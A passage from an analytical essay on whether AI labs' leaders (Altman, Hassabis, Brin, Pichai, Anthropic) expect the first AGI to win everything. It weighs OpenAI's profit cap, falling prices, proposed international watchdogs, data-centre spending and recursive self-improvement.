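Altman treated AGI as a prize large enough to justify enormous spending. Fortune (2024) reported in May 2024 that he had said in a talk at Stanford University that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could "figure out a way to pay the bills". "We're making AGI," he said. "It's going to be expensive." The top figure was about 15 times OpenAI's yearly revenue at the time and five times what Sutskever had thought in 2017 that all the hardware for AGI would cost. Vanian (2019) reported that Altman already expected in 2019 to need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised.

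Spending $50 billion a year makes sense for a 1 percent chance of $100 trillion, because that chance is worth $1 trillion on average. But every rival can make the same calculation. If five labs have equal chances of winning a single $10 trillion prize, each can justify spending up to $2 trillion. Together they could spend the full $10 trillion before anyone won it, leaving no net gain to share.

### Capture first, share afterwards

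There is a reasonable case for letting one organisation capture the wealth and then give it away. Few investors would fund AGI without the hope of a large return. A nonprofit could also send money across borders without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree on a tax. And if one organisation is going to capture the wealth anyway, it is better that it has promised to share it.

This works only if one company wins the whole market, or close to it. A company with a quarter of the market can give away only what it earns from that share. Altman told Forbes that he hoped for several AGIs, but OpenAI would then have much less to redistribute. The lead also has to last, because supporting a population takes income every year, and a monopoly that rivals break after six months can't provide it. A slow takeoff makes a lasting lead less likely because, as Bostrom said, it gives competitors time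 to catch up.

The winner must still be willing to share once it has the money. Brockman and Sutskever themselves warned in 2017 that Musk might choose to keep control of AGI, whatever he intended at the time. A company could also change its mind, because its investors and staff would by then have far more to lose from giving the money away.

Governments would also have to consent. A company that took in most of the world's income would take in most of what governments tax, and they would be unlikely to wait for it to share the money voluntarily. Its own government could seize the gains and spend them on its own citizens, while other governments could shut the company out. The more completely the company won, the more the plan to share the gains would depend on its goodwill, because nobody could force a company to share if it was strong enough to ignore every government.

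Hedley and colleagues object to relying on goodwill. Their signatories include former OpenAI employees and the Nobel-winning economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz. They pointed out in April 2025 that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public, and that OpenAI's proposed restructuring would remove nonprofit control and, reportedly, the limit on profits. They also listed promises that they said OpenAI had broken, including one to give a fifth of its computing power to the team responsible for making AGI safe, which would have been much less expensive than sharing trillions.

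The critics got part of what they wanted, perhaps because of their objection. The nonprofit kept control in the October 2025 restructuring, but it now holds about 26 percent of the shares, whereas the 2019 plan would have given it all returns above the limit.

OpenAI has since returned to the idea of a public fund, and its leaders now talk more about abundance and many AGIs. In April 2026 it proposed a national wealth fund that would pay returns directly to American citizens, according to Fortune (2026). AI companies would provide part of the initial money. The fund would hold assets from across the AI economy, so its payments would not depend on OpenAI winning.

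## Why does OpenAI's leadership now speak of many AGIs, abundance and low margins?

Altman began to speak of several AGIs while OpenAI was well ahead of its rivals. In March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how OpenAI would out-compete the large technology companies. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he expected "many AGIs in the world", so OpenAI did not have to out-compete everyone. It would contribute one and others would contribute theirs, and he thought it was good for these AGIs to differ in design and purpose.

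Altman explained that OpenAI could take this attitude because the cap on its investors' profits removed the "incentive to capture unlimited value". He worried about companies that still had that incentive. The first investors could earn 100 times their money and later ones much less, and he agreed that AGI could make far more than that. But the nonprofit was to get everything above the cap, so higher profits still meant more money for OpenAI as a whole. The New York Times profile that described his idea of capturing much of the world's wealth appeared in the same month, so he seems to have held both views at once. OpenAI dropped the cap in its October 2025 restructuring, so by Altman's own argument it now has the incentive he worried about in other companies.

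Sam Altman didn't expect the road to AGI to be peaceful. In a second interview with Fridman, in March 2024, he said it "should be a giant power struggle", according to transcript.lol's *Sam Altman*.

Two months later, Altman described a change in OpenAI's plans in a blog post about the model GPT-4o. He wrote that the founders had meant to build AI and use it themselves to benefit the world, but that it now looked as though OpenAI would build the AI and other people would do amazing things with it. A company that sells access to its AI shares the gains with its customers, who won't pay more than the AI is worth to them and will usually pay less. If it kept its AGI to itself, it could use it to enter every profitable business, which is close to what Altman had promised investors in 2019.

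In December 2024 Altman told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* (2024) reports that he expected the world to go on mostly as before, but with faster growth. He also thought that many of the dangers OpenAI had warned about would not come at the moment AGI arrived.

But a month later Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim to superintelligence, with which "we can do anything else". By December 2025 he was suggesting that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. He proposed calling a system superintelligent when it could do a better job than any person, even one helped by AI, as US president or as head of a major company or very large laboratory. If several companies can pass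 AGI without agreement on when it happened, being first to it can't be worth much, though being first to superintelligence might be.

### Ten times cheaper every year

Altman gave his fullest economic argument in *Three Observations*, published on 9 February 2025. He wrote that the intelligence of a model "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it" (Altman, 2025). This means that each tenfold rise in spending adds about the same amount of intelligence, so going from $1 billion to $10 billion adds as much as going from $10 billion to $100 billion. A company that spends twice as much as its rival gets only about 30% of the lead that spending ten times as much would give it. On this view, it is very expensive to gain a large lead by spending alone.

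He also said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, he said the price per token (a word or part of a word) fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold annual decline would have produced only about a 20-fold fall over that period. His figure fits the smaller GPT-4o mini, which was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. GPT-4o itself was only four to six times cheaper at launch. Prices clearly fell fast, but the measured rate depends heavily on which models one treats as equally capable.

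Altman's remaining observation was that the value to society of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He offered no data for this, and it works against the argument from the logarithm. If value grows super-exponentially, each step up in intelligence multiplies value by more than the step before, and eventually by more than ten. From then on, spending ten times as much creates more than ten times the value, and one company with all the money would create more value than five companies that split it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, and it is a common cause of monopoly. But Altman was writing about value to society, and if prices fall tenfold a year, users will get most of that value.

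Falling prices quickly reduce a leader's profit on each task. Suppose a task costs $100 on the best model today, $10 a year from now and $1 in two years, and the leader keeps $60 of the original $100 after paying for computing. Once rivals sell the same ability for $10, the leader has to match them, and if its own costs have also fallen tenfold, it keeps $6. A year later it keeps 60 cents, so it would have to sell 100 times as many tasks to make its original profit on that model. If it sold the same number each month and the price fell steadily, the model's lifetime profit would equal about five months of profit at the launch price.

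Usage may grow fast enough to make up for falling prices. Altman wrote that lower prices lead to much more use. Revenue rises whenever a tenfold price cut brings more than ten times the demand. But much of that revenue could go to whoever can sell cheaply on a huge scale, which need not be the first company to get there. The leader can still charge a lot for its newest model until a competitor matches it, so a company six months ahead has about six months before it needs another new model. Falling prices make any one lead short-lived, but the same company might renew its lead every time.

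Altman compared AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread through the whole economy and whose gains are so widely shared that people rarely think about transistor companies. But a leading company can keep high margins even when a technology spreads this widely. Intel often kept gross margins of around 60 percent while the price of a transistor collapsed, because for many years it was the first to make each new generation of chips.

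In June 2025, Altman forecast that the cost of intelligence would eventually fall to near the cost of electricity. In *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar pays for the electricity of about 29,000 queries. He wanted to work out how to keep superintelligence aligned with what people want, and then make it cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He also wrote that using AI to speed up AI research was already "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but didn't discuss whether that would help the leading lab more than its rivals.

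### Nobody should hold the ring

At TED in 2025, the interviewer, Chris Anderson, showed Altman a picture of the Ring of Power from *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts almost everyone who carries it. Musk had said the ring had corrupted Altman. According to *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI cutting corners on safety*, Altman asked for examples.

A year later, Sam Altman used the image of the ring of power himself. On 10 April 2026, hours after a man threw a firebomb at his house, he published a blog post about the attack and the feuds between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his explanation for the feuds. He wrote that the ring was "the totalizing philosophy of 'being the one to control AGI'", rather than AGI itself, and that it "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring, and said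 OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power".

This is a fair description of the founders' emails from 2015 to 2018. Altman also wrote that he was proud of having refused Musk the unilateral control he wanted over OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to 'Incendiary' New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. In the published emails, though, it was Brockman and Sutskever who objected to Musk having that control.

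In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman wrote that either "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" will hold power, or people will hold it in a decentralised way. He strongly preferred the second, but he did not argue that competition or falling prices would bring it about. He wrote that avoiding concentrated power would require democratic decisions about AI, not only the decisions of AI labs. He could also imagine periods in which OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which presumably means giving people less access to AI or less freedom in how they use it.

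### Forever low margin

Three days later, Altman went further at a conference held by the payments company Stripe. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Collison, who runs Stripe, raised the fear that AI labs would take over one software business after another and become a "hegemonic force". "I think some of them do want that," Altman replied. "We don't." He did not say which labs he meant.

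In 2019, Sam Altman talked of OpenAI capturing the light cone of all future value. He later wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter" was within reach, but a year after that he wanted OpenAI to become a utility that sells intelligence by the meter. He said he would be happy for it to be a "forever low margin" business as long as it was huge and growing fast.

He also argued that OpenAI would have little choice. Many customers had just moved from a competitor's coding product to OpenAI's, and he said that better AI makes such moves easier because a customer can tell an agent to do the switching. A company that raises its prices would then lose customers. The argument is good for coding tools, where the buyer can test two products on the same job, but weaker when a company has spent a year connecting one lab's agents to its private data and training its staff to use them.

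Altman had good reason to say this to that audience. Many of Stripe's customers build software, and some fear that OpenAI will copy their products, so a promise to keep prices low and stay out of their markets would appeal to them. He admitted that he didn't yet know exactly how to do it. OpenAI was also under pressure from Anthropic, which had reported annualized revenue of $30 billion, compared with OpenAI's latest figure of $25 billion, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. However, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's accounting added $8 billion to its figure. A company that has lost its lead has more reason to compete on price. This may help to explain the talk of low margins, but it can't explain why Altman was already predicting many AGIs in 2023.

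A company with low margins can still make large profits. In July, Altman said on the investment podcast *Invest Like the Best* that a modest margin on several trillion dollars of revenue would pay for training large models, according to Long Yue (龙玥) in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. A 10 percent margin on $3 trillion, about four times Amazon's 2025 revenue, would be $300 billion a year. OpenAI could also win most of the market with low margins, because low prices can protect a large company. A newcomer would have to match them before it had the scale to profit from them.

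Altman went on to say that OpenAI might stay ahead because better models attract more use, which brings in revenue to pay for the next model. *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (Huxiu 虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that he expected intelligence itself to become a commodity. He saw OpenAI's lasting advantages as the scale of its computing power, its ability to build more, and users' familiarity with its brand and the work habits they had formed around its products. That last advantage is hard to reconcile with what he told Stripe's customers in April about how easily people switch. Any rival with paying customers can also use its revenue to fund better models, so this cycle favours a few large companies over small ones more than it favours OpenAI over Anthropic or Google.

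The release of a new version of Kimi, a Chinese model, prompted these remarks. Altman said he had always assumed that good cheap models would exist. He said distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one, was not among his ten biggest worries. If he meant this, he was not counting on secrecy to preserve OpenAI's lead.

### Cheap to use, expensive to own

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promised an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and "a personal AGI" for "everyone on Earth". They wrote that OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist, had begun as a research lab, then become a product company, and was now entering a "third phase", in which the central question was how to make advanced AI abundant, affordable and easy to use. They wrote that a future could not be good if a small number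 of institutions controlled most of the capability and most of the gains. They also wanted an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary.

Their analogy is the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. The history of electricity supports them on abundance, but much less on the spread of control. About nine in ten American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s because private utilities didn't expect to profit from the lines. Connecting most of those farms took federal loans and farmers' cooperatives. Where utilities supplied electricity, each was usually the only seller in its area, and state commissions controlled its prices. Customers got cheap light but had no say in how the power station was run.

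A personal AGI could work the same way. If it runs in OpenAI's data centres, OpenAI can change it, raise its price or switch it off. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has more control, though usually over a weaker system. OpenAI released two open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its most powerful ones closed (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman voices fears*, 2026). Everyone could therefore have a personal AGI while four or five companies owned nearly all the machines that ran them.

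The planned scale makes this outcome more likely. In September 2025 Altman wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. That would be 52 gigawatts a year, about a tenth of average US electricity use. At $50 billion per gigawatt, a common estimate at the time, it would cost $2.6 trillion a year, and very few companies could raise even a tenth of that.

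Altman also expects computing power to stay scarce. He told Fridman in 2024 that it might become "the most precious commodity in the world", as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman* shows. According to Li Jia (李佳) in *奥特曼：廉价Token重塑创业规则*, he said in a talk at Stanford in June 2026 that there was a huge shortage, and that in a sense it would last as long as AI kept improving, because demand would grow faster than the hardware. This is hard to reconcile with permanently low margins. When buyers compete for a scarce good, its price rises to what they are willing to pay, however little it costs to make. Somebody would then earn high margins, though it might be the chipmakers and cloud companies that supply OpenAI.

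OpenAI says the shortage of computing power is the reason to build so much. In *Our principles* Altman admitted that buying huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue can "look weird", but said that it came from a belief in universal prosperity. In his 2025 post he gave the example of ten gigawatts that could perhaps either find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on Earth. With too little computing power, somebody has to choose between them, and whoever chooses has a great deal of power. This argument shows that the world would benefit from more data centres, but not that OpenAI should control them.

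### The critics' case

Altman's critics mostly compare his words with OpenAI's actions. In his April post he wrote that the democratic process should remain more powerful than companies. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, replied that OpenAI had fought legislatures whenever they tried to regulate AI. OpenAI lobbied against a California safety bill and for a weaker AI Act in the European Union. It had a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena to the home of a man whose nonprofit supported another California bill. It also backed an Illinois bill that would have protected it from liability for some serious harms if it published safety reports and had not caused them intentionally or recklessly. Fortune reported the same month that critics called OpenAI's policy proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

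Others suspect a commercial motive. Keegan suggested in *Altman* that *Our principles* might be a defence of advertising, which lets OpenAI offer more to people who don't pay. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the commentary on the TED interview, began his list of examples with OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control and the large shareholding that Altman then stood to receive.

Altman has replied that the greater danger of concentrated power comes from people who fear AI. He told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that he worried both about AI escaping human control and about what people would do to prevent it. He said some were so nervous that they felt "we should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which could leave a few companies or people in charge. SiliconANGLE took this as a reference to Amodei. Dresser had already made the charge more openly in an internal OpenAI memo in April,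 describing Anthropic's story as "the idea that a small group of elites should control AI". Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, called that a caricature.

In the same interview, Altman defended OpenAI's approach of releasing models, reporting accidents and correcting mistakes instead of trying to foresee every effect in the laboratory. He said OpenAI would be a platform on which others build, and that it had given up good products, such as its video app Sora and its Atlas browser, to concentrate on that (Huxiu, *Sam Altman最新访谈*, 2026). In September he welcomed a federal framework for AI safety (Revell, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*, 2026).

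The critics' stronger point is that nothing binds OpenAI to spread power if it later changes its mind. The profit cap was a binding rule of that kind, and OpenAI gave it up. The critics have not shown that Altman secretly wants OpenAI to win everything, since a company can oppose a particular bill and still sincerely dislike monopoly.

### Price cuts and limits, autumn 2026

Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reported in *OpenAI准备继续"大幅降价"，不担心赚不到钱* that by early September OpenAI had cut the price of one model by 80 percent and was ready to make further steep cuts. This is some evidence that Altman meant what he said about margins, though a company trying to drive out weaker rivals would cut prices too.

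The idea of a single winner still comes up at OpenAI. In October Altman told employees about three ways of developing AI safely that the industry had discussed. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run AI, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. The phrase echoes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who used burning all the world's GPUs as an example of what the first group with a controllable AGI might do to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. A firm that could do this would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. Altman was describing other people's proposals as well as his own preferences, so his remarks don't prove that he favours this one.

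At the end of that month, Altman publicly took the opposite position in a conversation with Stripe's other founder, John Collison, titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026). Parekh linked the conversation to OpenAI's vision of a "trillion AIs" and noted that it came out in the week Anthropic filed to go public.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, with new safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as "human capabilities grow", and added, "We must ensure that people remain in control of the future" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

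Such limits would make it harder for one company to win by having the smartest AI. The leader would have to wait at the limit while its rivals caught up, and the labs would then compete on price, reliability and how much computing power they could offer. Altman says OpenAI is strong in those areas, so the proposal would suit his company as well as the public. It would work only if every serious competitor kept to it, including those in China. If most labs stopped at the limit and one secretly went past it, that lab could gain a larger lead than it would have had in an open race.

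## Do Google DeepMind's leaders think that being first decides the outcome?

OpenAI's founders feared that Demis Hassabis might use AGI to become a dictator, but in public he described AGI as a tool for science. Soon after Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he told a Google conference that DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else", as IBTimes UK reported. By December of that year, he had also said that AI would speed up work on disease and other problems on which people were making slow progress, according to *Google's Intelligence Designer* (2014), a magazine profile reposted by Climateer Invest.

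The slogan implies that AGI could solve every other problem. Curing a disease or designing a better battery takes intelligence, so a machine with enough of it should be able to do both. This is close to Good's reasoning in 1965. But some problems need more than intelligence. A clinical trial lasts as long as patients take to recover, and a climate treaty needs governments to agree.

Even if the slogan is right, it supports only the claim that the prize is enormous, and leaves open who would own the cure or the battery. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold's predictions of the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, but Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that Hassabis founded, develops drugs commercially.

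Hassabis told the conference that DeepMind was meant to be "a kind of Apollo Programme mission for AI". Apollo was also a race, and winning it brought the United States prestige but no control over the Moon. The landings ended after three and a half years. The comparison suits a plan to concentrate talented people on one hard goal, but it doesn't support the idea that whoever gets there first takes everything.

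### A CERN for the last steps

Hassabis would prefer that no company took the last steps to AGI alone. He sometimes talks about "an international CERN equivalent for AI" (quoted in New Savanna, 2026). CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is jointly funded by its member states and publishes its results. In Hassabis's version, philosophers, social scientists and economists would join the engineers to work out what people want from AGI. He has also proposed a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

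If an international laboratory built the first AGI, no company would win, because the member states would control the result. But CERN's members could share easily because none of them expected to gain wealth or a military advantage by finding the Higgs boson first. An AI lab that joined such a project would have to share the most valuable thing it owns. The International Atomic Energy Agency deals with a technology that states want to keep for themselves, but it can inspect only with their permission, and North Korea expelled its inspectors and built nuclear weapons.

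There may also be too little time to build such an institution. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, almost eight years after the first proposal for a laboratory. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis put the chance of AGI by the end of the decade at 50 percent, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, a summary of his panel with Amodei. By October he expected it within two or three years, which would mean 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Suleyman, has for many years put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. If AGI does arrive by 2029, an institution that takes as long as CERN did would open after somebody had built it.

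Hassabis also sets a higher bar for AGI than most of his rivals. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, Hassabis proposed a test in February 2026 in which an AI would receive only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and would have to work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. If each lab uses its own test, several could claim to be first, and a rival could announce AGI years before Hassabis would accept that anyone had it.

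### Warnings about the race

In January 2023, Hassabis told Time magazine that he would advise against moving fast and breaking things. That May, he, Altman and others said in a one-sentence joint statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Hassabis became more specific about racing in 2025. At a Paris summit in February, he said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He thought rules would work only if most nations agreed to them, and compared the poor prospects for agreement with those for climate policy. "There seems to be less cooperation," he said. "That doesn't bode well." The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. In April he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that racing might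 tempt some developers to cut corners on safety.

The reason for the warning is that a lab that spends an extra month testing a model gives its rivals a month to catch up or get ahead. This happens in any competitive market. A careful lab loses some sales if several companies will share the market, but it might lose everything if the first AGI takes all. A lab that believes the first AGI will take all therefore has much more reason to skip the tests, so this belief can make the race more dangerous even if it is false.

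In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis wrote that the field was "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He compared AGI to fire and electricity, and thought it might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He wrote that progress at the frontier was outpacing people's understanding of it, and that developers were not giving themselves the time to get the next step right.

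He proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. At first, frontier labs would voluntarily share their models with it up to 30 days before release, and it would test whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Once the tests had proved reliable, models from any country would have to pass them before release in the United States. Less capable models would be exempt. If the danger was serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

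This plan assumes that several labs will stay near the front, since a single leader could slow down without coordinating with anyone. But it does less to prevent a single winner than the CERN plan would, because the tests come before release and a company could use its strongest model for research without releasing it. If the first AGI gives its owner a decisive lead, the owner will probably gain much of that lead before releasing anything to customers. A coordinated slowdown could prevent this, but Hassabis doesn't explain how the body would find out what each lab was training.

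Nadella and Suleyman endorsed Hassabis's proposal for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog, and Altman and Musk both called it thoughtful, Fortune (2026) reported. Their praise committed his rivals to little, though, because the first stage was voluntary. Hassabis wanted the watchdog to be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

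In October he seemed more wary of rules. He told the Wall Street Journal, 程 reports, that it would be wrong to regulate something people don't yet fully understand, because bad regulation does more harm than none. The two views are compatible if he objects mainly to fixed laws, since the standards body would update its tests about every quarter. But in July he also wanted compulsory tests to follow quickly once the voluntary ones worked.

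### Brin's final race

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has shown less regret about racing. He and fellow co-founder Larry Page hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Brin told Google's Gemini staff that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google had "all the ingredients to win this race", according to Fortune (2025). *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* prints his memo, in which he recommended working 60 hours a week and coming to the office at least every weekday. The New York Times, which first reported the memo, wrote that he also wanted staff to use Google's AI for more of their coding, because AI that improved itself would lead to AGI.

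The word "final" suggests that the losers won't get another chance, but Brin didn't say what the winner would receive. He was asking people to work longer hours, and a race with a finish line motivates people better than an endless contest for market share. He also complained that Google was making "nanny products" with too many filters, and removing filters is close to the kind of corner-cutting that worried Hassabis.

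That May, Brin appeared on stage with Hassabis at Google's developer conference and declared that Google would build the first AGI, according to VentureBeat. When the interviewer asked whether one company would reach AGI and end the competition, Brin supposed that some company or country would get there first. But he expected others to follow, because AI labs had quickly matched one another's advances. Hassabis said that the first systems needed to be safe and reliable, and that people might then use them to produce many more systems with the same safe design.

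These answers are better evidence than the memo because Brin and Hassabis were asked about this point directly. Brin wanted to be first but did not expect the first AGI to be the only one. Hassabis thought being first mattered because the first AGI could be a pattern for the rest. Its builder would then have a large influence on safety without necessarily earning most of the money. But that influence depends on other labs copying the safe design, and they might prefer a faster or cheaper one. Hassabis has also said that a slight lead might widen if AI systems become good at improving their own code.

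### Pichai's bet

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts on an earnings call that underinvesting in AI was much riskier than overinvesting, and that not investing to be at the front had "a much more significant downside". If Google built too many data centres, he said, it could use them for its other businesses. Alphabet's capital spending had reached $13.2 billion in the second quarter, up 91 percent from a year earlier, mostly because of AI, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

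This is an asymmetric bet, meaning that one kind of wrong guess costs much more than the other. Suppose a set of data centres would earn Google $100 billion after all costs if demand for AI is strong. If it isn't, Google uses most of them for search and video and loses $20 billion. Building them then makes money on average if the chance of strong demand is greater than one in six.

Pichai's argument doesn't require a single winner. The $100 billion could be Google's quarter of the $400 billion that four companies earn between them, or the average gain from a one-in-four chance of winning all of it. Most shareholders would prefer the steady quarter. Google also had a business to defend, since a rival's chatbot could take much of its search advertising without being anywhere near AGI.

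Two years later, the bet had gone well. Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, reported that Alphabet's revenue had grown 24 percent in a year and its cloud revenue 82 percent. Yet Google was behind its rivals. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Google's next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its June launch date and that the company had lost senior researchers to OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can evidently trail its rivals for months and still make a lot of money from the boom. Google even profits when its competitor Anthropic does well, because it has invested in Anthropic and rents computing power to it.

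But Pichai puts Google's own AGI work ahead of renting computing power to other companies. In July 2026 he said that the first priority for Google's AI chips was what the company needed to "compete at the frontier in terms of AGI development", according to 9to5Google (2026). Google could have rented those chips to waiting cloud customers, so he must think that competing at the frontier is worth more than the rental income. Still, that is a more modest aim than winning a race that decides the outcome.

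In August Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described a riskier bet. He said that recursive self-improvement was a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending (Efrati, *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’*). According to The Next Web, he also warned of an "AI air pocket", in which companies spend the money and the revenue never comes. In 2024 Pichai said that Google would find other uses for spare data centres, but if the spending pays off only once AI can improve itself, those uses are probably too small to cover the loss. The bet could still pay off for several companies, unless the leader's AI improves too fast for the others to keep up.

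### Why race and warn against racing?

In January 2026 Hassabis explained why Google wouldn't stop on its own. He said that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. If Google stopped alone, the others would carry on and Google would have less say over how AGI turned out. He can therefore prefer a joint slowdown and still choose to race rather than drop out if the others don't agree to one.

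New Savanna objects that this is easy to say, because nobody expects all the other players to agree soon. The July proposal partly answers that objection. According to Axios, Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab heads and European officials before he published it. That is more effort than he would have needed just to sound responsible, though Google gave up nothing by making the proposal.

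Hassabis also thinks it matters who leads. He hopes that DeepMind and Google can "be a role model", as he put it in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma*. When an interviewer asked him in January why people should trust Google, he pointed to its origins as a PhD project, its scientific culture and the members of its board. Together with his remark about the first systems being a pattern for later ones, this makes a case that careful people should race to build AGI, because somebody will build it and the first version will influence the rest.

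But every lab says something like this. People who doubted that the leading lab was responsible enough started OpenAI and later Anthropic, and each time the existing labs gained another competitor. Outsiders have no good way to tell which lab deserves to lead.

DeepMind's history shows how hard it is to rely on a lab's good intentions. When Google bought it in 2014, the contract ruled out military use of its technology. By 2025 Google was selling that technology to several armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel, as the interviewer pointed out in Time's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. Asked whether he had compromised to be able to build AGI, Hassabis said he didn't think so. There may be good reasons to sell AI to democratic governments, but the promise DeepMind got in writing didn't last.

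The best reply to the objection is outside testing, because people would then have to trust the test results instead of the lab's opinion of itself. The standards body could do some of this testing, but Hassabis expected the industry to provide most of its funding, and the labs would help design the first tests. The body would also judge how dangerous a model is, which is easier to measure than whether its owner would use power well.

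Hassabis now has less control over how fast Google moves. On 5 August 2026 he gave up daily management of DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the Gemini models, reports to Pichai. Three weeks after lamenting the race, Hassabis wrote in his note to staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here". His confidence is unsurprising, since he was trying to reassure people after a run of departures, but he also gave a reason for it. He wrote that only Google was world-class at every layer, from infrastructure and cloud services to models and applications.

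That claim describes a lasting advantage that doesn't depend on building the first AGI. It also helps explain why Hassabis disagreed with a memo leaked in 2023, in which a Google engineer argued that freely available models would overtake those of Google and OpenAI because neither company had any special advantage. Hassabis confirmed that the memo was real but said he had other ideas about where Google's edge would come from. Google has its own chips and an app that more than 950 million people use every month, so it can survive being second to a new model, while smaller labs have much less to fall back on.

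### Catching up with Gemini 4

Google recovered in the autumn. In September it was still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, but between 13 October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major reason for the better models and faster releases (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Google's AI systems now help researchers design, train and debug their successors, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs by itself, and he said people would continue to oversee it. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, adds that he considered recursive self-improvement a significant factor in DeepMind's stronger competitive position.

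It is hard to know how much of the recovery came from self-improvement. Pichai had said in July that the next generation needed a much larger base model, and Google had the chips to train one. Google also had a reason to credit self-improvement, because Sekhon had recently used it to justify the industry's spending.

If Kavukcuoglu is right, though, self-improvement helped a company that had fallen behind. That is evidence against the idea that the first lab to use AI in its research will stay ahead permanently. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did all the research, because the leader might then improve its systems faster than a rival's staff could respond.

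## What has Anthropic's leadership said about a lead that nobody can close?

Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". TechCrunch quoted the deck on 6 April 2023 in *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI*. According to the deck, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion more within two years to compete with OpenAI and enter a dozen industries.

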